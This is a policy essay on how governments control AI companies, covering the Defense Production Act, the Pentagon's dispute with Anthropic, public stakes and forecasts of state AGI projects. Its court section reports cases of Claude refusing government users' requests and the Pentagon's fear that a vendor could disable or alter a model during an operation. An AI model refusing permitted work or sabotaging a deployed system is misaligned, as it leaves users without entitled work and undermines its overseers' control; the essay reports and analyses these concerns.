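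China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further by allowing the state, once it has ordered a mobilisation, to requisition privately held materials, equipment, facilities and services. Companies must comply. The law also makes most men aged 18 to 60 and most women aged 18 to 55 liable for defence service, which includes supporting the armed forces and keeping essential production going. China would therefore have a much clearer legal basis than the United States for ordering engineers to keep working.

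The biggest difference is in the courts. The steel companies got their mills back within two months because judges could overrule the president in wartime. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional. A Chinese AI company might be able to dispute the amount of compensation, but it could not expect a court to stop the seizure.

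## How governments control companies without taking them over

A government that seizes a company faces lawsuits and a compensation bill, and the best staff may leave. It can often get what it wants with fewer of these problems through soft nationalisation, which leaves the company in private hands. It can influence the company as a customer or shareholder, issue compulsory orders, or decide which products the company may release.

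Each tool usually gives the government control over only one kind of decision, but several together can give it much wider control. Suppose a company sold mainly to the army, needed a licence for every new product and had a government director who could veto its plans. Its managers might still hire staff and choose suppliers, but the government would make enough of the important decisions for the company's work to count as a state-run programme.

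### Contracts and security clearances

A government can set the requirements for a fighter aircraft and also decide who else may buy it. Congress banned exports of Lockheed Martin's F-22 in 1998, so the company could not sell it to Japan, which wanted to buy it.

A dominant customer can reshape an industry. At a dinner in 1993, the deputy defense secretary, William Perry, told the heads of the big defence companies that spending cuts would leave too little work for all of them. A wave of mergers followed. The Pentagon did not buy or close any of the companies itself, but it let them charge some of the cost of merging to their contracts. By 2022 it counted five large aerospace and defence contractors, down from 51 in the 1990s, and was worried about the lack of competition.

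Companies and their employees need security clearances to do secret work. This gives the government a say over who can run a project and, to some extent, who can own the company. The American arm of BAE Systems, a British company, operates under an agreement that puts US citizens with clearances in charge of its classified work and limits what the parent company can see. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, American judges have rarely second-guessed a refusal of clearance.

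The threat of withdrawing contracts is only as strong as a company's need for government work. A shipyard that lost the navy's orders might have to close, but the leading AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, so a government that wants to change their decisions has to threaten more than the loss of a contract. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, a small sum for a company that hopes for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

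### What the Defense Production Act allows

Under the main power of the Defense Production Act, an official can assign a priority rating to a government order. The company receiving the order must put it ahead of its other work and pass the rating on to its suppliers. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. An AI company might, for example, have to reserve computing power for the armed forces while its other customers waited.

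The Act also contains several powers that do not involve compulsory orders:

- **Paying for capacity.** Section 303 lets the government make purchases, commit to future ones and finance new production. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes how Trump made this money available for producing, refining and transporting oil.
- **Demanding information.** The Biden administration used the Act to make the developers of major AI systems report their safety test results, as Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, described. Trump cancelled the order behind this requirement in January 2025.
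- **Letting competitors cooperate.** Section 708 gives companies some protection from antitrust law if they act under an agreement that the president has initiated. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the attorney general must first find that national defence requires the agreement and that nothing less restrictive would reasonably do. In his second term Trump has authorised such agreements for munitions and nuclear energy.

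AI companies could in principle use an agreement under section 708 to share information about attacks or set common safety tests. But the president would have to start it, and no court has ruled in a published decision on how far the protection extends.

Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly when using the Defense Production Act. Biden invoked it in 2022 during a shortage of baby formula. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that both parties have turned a law for mobilising industry in wartime into a general tool for subsidising the industries they favour. Presidents still use it for its original purpose too. Trump invoked it in June 2026 after the war with Iran had strained American stocks of interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

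The Act has limits. The president cannot use it to control wages or prices without Congress's approval, or to control the general distribution of a material unless the material is scarce and essential to national defence. The regulations let a company refuse a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Most of the powers, including those over compulsory orders and finance, expire unless Congress renews them, but the antitrust protection is permanent. Grabow and Akin both still wrote about the Act as a working tool in October 2026.

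### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

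In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover.

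The Pentagon held that the president and his appointees should decide how the armed forces operate within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Manufacturers often know the faults of their products better than their customers do. Aircraft makers, for example, set limits on speed and load. This supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. Its limit on surveillance was harder to defend as purely technical, because it also expressed a view about what a government should do. But companies are normally free to sell on their own terms, and the Pentagon could buy from others.

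#### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since they treat the same company as both a threat to national security and essential to it.

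The Pentagon never issued an order under the Act, so no court has ruled on whether it could have. An order for the existing model without the two contractual limits would have covered a product Anthropic already made, though the company could have argued that the limits were part of its regular terms of sale. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have been harder to enforce because, according to Rozenshtein, a court might see it as an order for a different product.

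Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

That last sentence was much more dangerous to Anthropic than losing the contract. Amazon and Google both work for the armed forces and rent computing power to Anthropic. If they had obeyed, Anthropic might not have been able to run its models for anyone.

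Federal agencies obeyed almost at once. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used it. But the Pentagon kept negotiating. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

#### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Congress enacted the first, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, because it feared that foreign suppliers might let attackers into military systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

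| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld by two votes to one |

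In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic was not an adversary under section 3252, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. She rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims and accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

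The government's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. That spring, government agencies had also begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin concluded that the government did not fear sabotage.

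In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit case on the 2018 law, Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion focused on what Anthropic could do before it delivered a model. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counted as "manipulating" the product, even if the company meant no harm. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

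The majority also pointed to cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. One, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had fixed the problem promptly. The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, while Lin thought this reason was partly a pretext for punishing the company's public criticism.

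Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had been thinking of threats such as foreign sabotage, not of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat".

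The Pentagon has some reason to worry about training, because its tests before use might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same worry applies to every supplier, since all the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests. The ruling could therefore give the Pentagon considerable influence over how those companies design their models for military customers. Congress could reduce that influence by requiring evidence of bad intent.

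#### The position in December 2026

Anthropic won under section 3252, but the designation under the 2018 law is still in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors can still use Claude for other work, and the designation does not bar the rest of the federal government from buying it.

Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* says they thought Hegseth had reached his conclusion first and found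 reasons afterwards. The timing gives their view some support, since he announced the designation four days before he signed the formal determination.

On November 18 the government replied that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the judges had still not decided whether to rehear it. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

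Going to court also took time. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing the needs of a military at war with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic had estimated that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. A smaller company might have given in long before the first judgment.

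### Approval before release

A government can also control a company by deciding whether and when it may release a product. China does this with chatbots. Since 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register most generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public. Official guidance says a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions that it ought not to answer, many of them political. The government formally decides only whether the public can use the model, but developers have to consider the test while building the model.

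The United States has no general requirement that companies get permission before releasing an AI model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of business leaders was still asking Congress that month to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The law may change in 2027, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and some of them want stricter reporting and auditing of AI companies.

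The government has already stopped people from using a released model. Anthropic had to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026. The order restricted who could use the models and did not dictate what Anthropic built, but its effect was close to a veto on release. Under a licensing law, the government would normally have to publish its criteria, but it can skip that step with an urgent order. This is useful in a real emergency but easy to abuse.

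In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment does not itself give him power over private companies, because under the Supreme Court's *Youngstown* decision the president's authority must come from Congress or the Constitution.

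The accord still matters because a company that broke its promises would need the same government to buy its products, approve its exports and let its models stay online. The threat of refusal can work without appearing in the agreement, but it is also hard for outsiders to see or challenge.

### Profits, votes and vetoes

Lawyers can separate a share's vote from its claim on profits, as they did with Anthropic's special shares, and they can add a veto over particular decisions. A government with one special share and no claim on the profits may be able to stop the company from closing a factory or moving abroad. But a veto by itself does not let the government choose the managers or tell them what to build.

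#### Britain and Anglo-Persian Oil

Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the Royal Navy, wanted its ships to burn oil instead of coal, but Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil. In 1914 the government agreed to invest £2.2 million in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP, which needed money to develop its Iranian oilfield. The Navy also signed a long-term fuel contract with the company. The House of Commons approved the investment by 254 votes to 18.

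The government received a majority of the votes and the right to appoint two directors, who could veto any decision. The Treasury promised in a letter that they would use the veto only on matters such as foreign policy and military needs, and leave ordinary business to the company. The directors apparently never used it. Britain had in effect bought a secure supply of fuel and a share of the profits, while private managers continued to run the company. The government sold its last shares in 1987.

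The British government's majority stake in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company caused trouble abroad. When Iran nationalised the company's assets in 1951, Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and in 1953 British and American intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister. Britain might well have done the same for a fully private company, because it needed the oil. Even so, foreign governments would have similar reasons to distrust an AI company in which the American government held a large stake, particularly if their own officials used its models.

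#### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump first called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China, then suggested the stake to him, and Tan agreed. The government paid $8.9 billion, which Intel was already due to receive under federal programmes, mostly the CHIPS Act.

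The government's stake in Intel gives it a large claim on the company's profits but little formal control. It has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. However, it received the right to buy another 5 per cent at a fixed price if Intel stops owning most of its chip factories. This right works a little like a veto because it makes selling the factories more expensive for Intel.

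When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the U.S. government demanded a "golden share" as a condition of approving the sale. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president appoint a director and block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing mills early. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at a mill in Illinois, but reversed the decision after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, objected and raised the possibility of a veto.

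Britain also used golden shares when it privatised companies in the 1980s. It still has one in Rolls-Royce, which lets it block a sale of the company's nuclear business. A golden share works best when the government can predict which decisions it will want to control. This is reasonably easy for a steel company, but few people drafting a golden share for an AI company in 2020 would have thought to include access to the model's weights.

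#### China's one per cent stakes

In 2021 a company backed by China's internet regulator took 1 per cent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. State investors have since acquired similar holdings in subsidiaries of other internet companies, including Alibaba. Because the stakes are so small, their main purpose seems to be influence over what the platforms publish rather than profit.

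The Chinese government could already fine the companies or suspend their apps, so it did not need the shares to get its way. A board seat also gives it early information. An official who attends meetings can object to a plan before the company announces it, and the public may never hear of the objection.

| Stake | Claim on profits | Votes | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Persian Oil, 1914 | Large | A majority | Yes, but limited by a promise |
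| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | 9.9%, mostly cast with the board | None |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | None | One director | Over listed decisions |
| ByteDance subsidiary, 2021 | 1% | One director of three | Reported, over content |
| Altman's idea for OpenAI, 2026 | 5% | Not settled | None reported |
| Sanders's proposal, 2026 | 50% | 50%, with board seats | Enough votes to block decisions |

### Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

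By late 2026 the second Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the policy. Most of the money had gone into Intel, and none of the 41 was a leading AI developer.

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposal for a public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and says Anthropic was not taking part. In July it emerged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of his company. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, he suggested that other leading AI companies contribute a similar amount so that the public could share in the gains. His proposal appears to have been only under discussion.

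Senator Sanders's proposed tax, paid in shares, would go much further by giving the government exactly half of the votes. The government could then block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass its own proposals.

Trump has remained interested in government stakes in companies but has not committed himself. When TIME magazine asked him in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He reportedly ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. On November 23 he told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia, the chipmaker, but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The next day he told the *New York Post* that it was "probably not too late". Officials then told the news site Semafor that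 people should take the idea seriously, but the administration had announced no deal.

#### The case for sharing the profits

Trump argued in June that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). A more serious version of the argument is that if AI replaces a lot of human work, income will move from employees to the owners of AI companies, and taxes on wages will bring in less. Shares in those companies would give the public part of that income. Taxpayers have also paid for much of the research and some of the factories AI depends on.

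If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent government stake would be worth $50 billion, or only about $150 for each American. The federal government already taxes the profits of American companies at 21 per cent. If a company paid the full rate, a 5 per cent stake would give the public just under 4 per cent of its pre-tax profits, raising the public's total claim to about 25 per cent. Raising the tax would have a similar effect without giving any official a shareholder vote.

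Shares have one advantage over a tax on profits. An AI company may lose money for years while it builds data centres, and would pay little tax during that time, but its shares could still rise in value. Early shareholders gain a lot if the company succeeds.

Supporters of Sanders's approach can argue that a public stake should give the government some control, because decisions about a technology this important should not be left to a few founders. That is a fair objection to how the companies are run now. But in practice, whichever administration was in office would hold the stake's votes, in addition to its powers as a regulator and customer.

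### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The government might favour Intel over its competitors when it awards contracts, for example. He adds that the administration has acquired its stakes without congressional approval. In the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, Congress authorised the fund used to rescue the banks.

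A stake could also make the government slower to act on safety. Suppose it owned 10 per cent of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and delaying a risky model would reduce the company's value by 5 per cent. The delay would cost the government $5 billion, and whoever ordered it would have to defend the loss. Corporation tax already gives the government some interest in high profits, but officials don't see lost tax revenue on the day of the decision, as they could see a fall in the share price, and the tax does not favour one company over another.

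Altman's idea of a fund with shares in all the leading companies would reduce the temptation to favour one of them, but not the temptation to regulate the whole industry leniently. If every large developer had the same safety problem, the fund would lose money on all of them when a regulator intervened.

A government can have this conflict of interest without owning shares. Under a rule from January 2026, the US government receives part of the proceeds when it allows certain AI chips to be sold to China. It therefore earns money by approving sales, although export controls are meant to block dangerous ones. Officials may also have private interests. House Democrats opened an inquiry in November into whether Nvidia shares linked to Lutnick's family had influenced his department's decisions about chip exports.

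A few rules would make public stakes safer. The shares could be non-voting, and an independent manager with no access to regulators' confidential information could hold them. That would answer Trump's worry about insider trading, since the person deciding when to sell would not know that an export licence was about to be refused. Congress could authorise the fund and decide where the income went. If the government also wanted a veto, Congress could list the decisions it covered and require officials to publish their reasons each time they used it. These rules would prevent most of what Sanders wants from his stake, but they would preserve the financial benefit that Trump and Altman talk about.

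They would not prevent informal pressure. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive five days earlier. It reinstated him by November 23, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so, according to Lau and colleagues. Huang denied that Trump had pressured the board. The government had no shares, vote or veto in Nvidia, but it decided which chips the company could sell to China.

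## Whether AGI development will or should pass to government

At the end of 2026, the American government can pressure AI companies in many ways, but it does not run any of the leading ones. Whether it will take them over is a forecasting question, separate from whether it should, so someone can expect a takeover and still dread it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast in 2024. In *Situational Awareness* he predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI through an effort he calls "The Project". His argument has four steps:

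1. Superintelligence will be decisive in war. He expects it to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s.
2. Scientists, executives and officials will come to see this as AI improves. Frightening demonstrations will help, such as a system that hacks critical infrastructure by itself.
3. Companies cannot protect the technology from a determined state. Only a government can vet and monitor the staff closely enough and physically defend the data centres.
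4. The government will therefore take charge, because neither companies nor ordinary regulation could cope with a crisis that changes every week.

He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. His precedent for such a sudden change was March 2020, when the United States went from playing down covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP.

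Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive rather than normative, but he also writes that the project is the only sane option, and some readers take the essay as a recommendation. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes it as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that presenting AI as a matter of national security helps to create the dangerous world the essay describes. This is a fair worry, because officials who believe a government takeover is inevitable have little reason to work on alternatives. But it does not make the forecast wrong, since the forecast could come true partly because officials believe it.

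### The forecast against events up to December 2026

So far, events support only a weaker version of the military claim. AI has become useful to the armed forces, but it has not made their other weapons obsolete. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude badly enough to threaten Anthropic with a compulsory order, but it was also short of interceptor missiles. These events don't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction, because he expects AI to make other weapons obsolete only in the early 2030s.

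Aschenbrenner's prediction of officials' alarm has been more accurate, judging by the White House accord and the new "Super Intelligence Force". He predicted their response less well. They accepted voluntary promises from the companies, and Trump reportedly ruled out nationalising them.

The record on security is harder to interpret. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (June 2024) quoted his warning that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without a publicly confirmed case. Linwei Ding took Google's files before the prediction, and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying its model's abilities by questioning it rather than through a leak. A successful theft might well stay secret, so the lack of a known case proves little.

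Government control might also do less for security than Aschenbrenner expects. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project built from existing components could have Chinese sabotage devices hidden in its data centres. Putting officials in charge would not change who made those components, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

The takeover has not happened. The leading companies have not merged into a national effort, their researchers have not moved to a secure site, and Congress has not provided trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, and it is broad. He thinks the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the firms that own the data centres. The forecast is easier to test if it means that the most advanced models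 come from a state-run programme, which they do not yet. Although the Commerce Department decided in June who could use two of Anthropic's models, Anthropic itself had decided to build them.

Kalash (2026) thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies outright, but argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun through public stakes, procurement and export controls. In India, for example, the government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a company it has supported. He is right that states are claiming more influence, but calling a small stake nationalisation blurs the difference between owning shares and controlling a company.

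The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore the weakest. Officials can believe that AI is vital to national security and still prefer contracts and orders, which cost much less than a takeover. They could also act too late. If the first system that frightens them arrives after several companies and countries have the chips and methods to build another, taking over one developer will not secure much. A government that moved in time might not announce a project, and could instead send officials to the leading company to ask for its cooperation.

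### Technologies that stayed in private hands

Other technologies meet Aschenbrenner's conditions but have not led to a Manhattan Project. Armies depend on electricity, explosives and computers, yet private companies make most of them in the United States, and the government is often not the largest customer. The government can leave these industries open because it protects the last few steps of making a weapon. A foreign engineer who understands electricity and jet engines cannot build a B-2 bomber without the plans and the people who know how to use them.

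The examples are less clear-cut than they seem. During the Second World War the US Army owned dozens of explosives and ammunition plants, but companies such as DuPont ran them. The Army also paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, but academics at the University of Pennsylvania built it. Britain and France nationalised electricity in the 1940s, mainly for economic reasons. Governments have often taken over production in a major war or for economic reasons, but they have seldom tried to keep a whole general-purpose technology for themselves.

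Whether government will or should take over AGI development depends largely on whether AGI will be an ingredient, like electricity, or a finished weapon. In 2024 there was good evidence that models were ingredients. GPT-4 alone could solve only about 2 per cent of a set of real programming problems, but Devin, a product that added tools and a way of working through a task, solved 14 per cent or more. The armed forces could have kept such additions secret and left the underlying models to the market. This argument gets weaker as models need less help, because if a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, there are few additions to keep secret. A government can also control the supply of advanced chips more easily than it could ever have controlled the knowledge of how to make electricity.

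Private investors now also fund AI on a scale that only states used to manage, roughly matching the national project Berg and Ho imagined. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis attributing 38 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, although some economists dispute the figure.

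An industry that matters so much to the economy does not need the state to start it, but the government has more reason to intervene if the industry gets into trouble. A takeover might then look more like the 2008 bank rescues than the Manhattan Project.

### How often the government has controlled major innovations

Another way to forecast is to start with how often the US government has controlled important innovations. The researcher Woehlke used 27.5 cases from 1886 to 2023 that Bill Anderson-Samways had collected, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. The government counted as controlling an innovation if it made at least half of the important decisions. When several parties shared control, the case counted as a fraction.

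The total came to 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations:

7.7 / 27.5 = 28 per cent

Woehlke then divided the cases by period and by cost. The government controlled 5.4 of the 15.5 innovations from the world wars and the Cold War (35 per cent), but only 2.3 of the 12 from peacetime (19 per cent). It controlled 3 of the 8 projects that cost the equivalent of more than a billion dollars today (38 per cent) and 4.7 of the 19.5 cheaper ones (24 per cent). AGI will probably be expensive too, and counting each expensive project three times for that reason raises the overall rate to 31 per cent. The rate of government control showed no clear decline over time.

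To apply the figures to AGI, Woehlke gave the next ten years a weight of 56 per cent and later years 44 per cent, based on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If the United States and China are in a cold war for those ten years, and 30 per cent of later years are also years of war or cold war, the estimate is:

0.56 × 35 + 0.44 × (0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 19) = 30 per cent

A more peaceful future gives about 20 per cent. Both figures assume that someone does build AGI.

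#### What happens if disputed cases change

The study's labels are open to challenge. One reader objected that it recorded no government control over the aeroplane or the decoding of the human genome. Woehlke replied that the Wright brothers, who invented the aeroplane, had no link to the government in 1903. That is reasonable for the invention, but by the Second World War companies such as Boeing and Lockheed were building aircraft largely to government order. The genome label is harder to defend because the government played a large part in the public project, although Celera and foreign partners also did a good deal of the work.

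With so few cases, changing one or two labels matters a lot:

| How the two cases count | All cases | War or cold war | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 28% | 35% | 19% |
| Genome half under US government control | 30% | 35% | 24% |
| Genome fully under US government control | 32% | 35% | 28% |
| Genome and the aeroplane of 1903 fully under control | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Genome fully under control, and the aeroplane counted as a government-controlled wartime technology | 35% | 39% | 30% |

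The overall rate changes by only a few points, but the gap between the wartime and peacetime rates can disappear. The fourth row requires counting the Wright brothers' work as government-controlled, which few historians would accept because the government did not control it. But counting half of the genome project as government-controlled is easy to defend, and that alone reduces the gap from 16 points to 11.

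Chance could also explain the gap. If the 27.5 cases were a random sample, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 47 per cent. The differences between war and peace and between expensive and cheap projects are both smaller than their standard errors, which are about 17 and 20 points respectively. But the cases are not a random sample. The list omits CRISPR gene editing, for example, and its wartime cases come mostly from 1914 to 1991, a period that differed from others in many ways besides war.

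Woehlke also estimates that contractors completed only 22 per cent of the government-controlled innovations (1.7 of 7.7). But the study counts the Manhattan Project's staff as government employees, when most of them worked for contractors. Reclassifying the project as contractor work would raise the share to about 35 per cent, if the project counts as one whole innovation.

The study shows that government control of a major innovation is uncommon but not rare, which is evidence against treating a state AGI project as either certain or absurd. It cannot show how much a new cold war would change the odds. It also includes technologies that the government developed from the start, such as the atomic bomb, whereas AGI would have to pass to the government from companies that are already building it, so 28 per cent is probably too high a starting estimate of the chance of a formal state programme.

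### What the US-China commission recommended

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress in November 2024 to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The proposal was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year. Congress created the commission in 2000, and Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered* calls it well respected in Washington.

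The commission's actual proposals were more modest than the comparison suggests. It wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. According to MeriTalk, it also wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority levels for government orders under the Defense Production Act. It did not give a specific investment plan.

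These measures would have made the government a larger and more demanding customer. Whether that amounted to a state AGI programme would have depended on the contracts. Officials could have used the contracts to decide which models to train and who could use those models, or only to buy what the companies were already making. There is no public sign that Congress has created the programme.

### What the Genesis Mission does

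Trump has launched a programme with a similar slogan. His executive order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order does not mention AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI tools in a single platform, train models for particular scientific fields, and apply them to at least 20 problems in areas such as nuclear fusion and critical materials. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, wants to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). He has complained that people focus too much on the AI and forget that it is "AI for something" (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform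 this year*).

The Energy Department showed the Genesis Mission platform in a recorded video in July 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes how researchers sign in, pick a frontier model and receive a key to use it without waiting for their institution to buy access. They can also use laboratory data and simulation tools. On the same day, the department announced awards to 278 teams. The largest was $60 million over three years to make nuclear facilities faster and cheaper to build.

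Another $159 million followed in October for larger projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). By then the Department of Energy had adopted the administration's new vocabulary, and its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the latest of the mission's 297 projects as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Despite the new term, the projects still apply AI to scientific problems.

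The programme's funding is small by the standards of AI companies. Scientific American noted at the launch that Trump's order set no defined budget. A year later, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Companies had committed $2.5 billion, including computing power and access to their models. Both houses of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for work on the mission in 2027. That ceiling is about a five-hundredth of the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's imagined national project.

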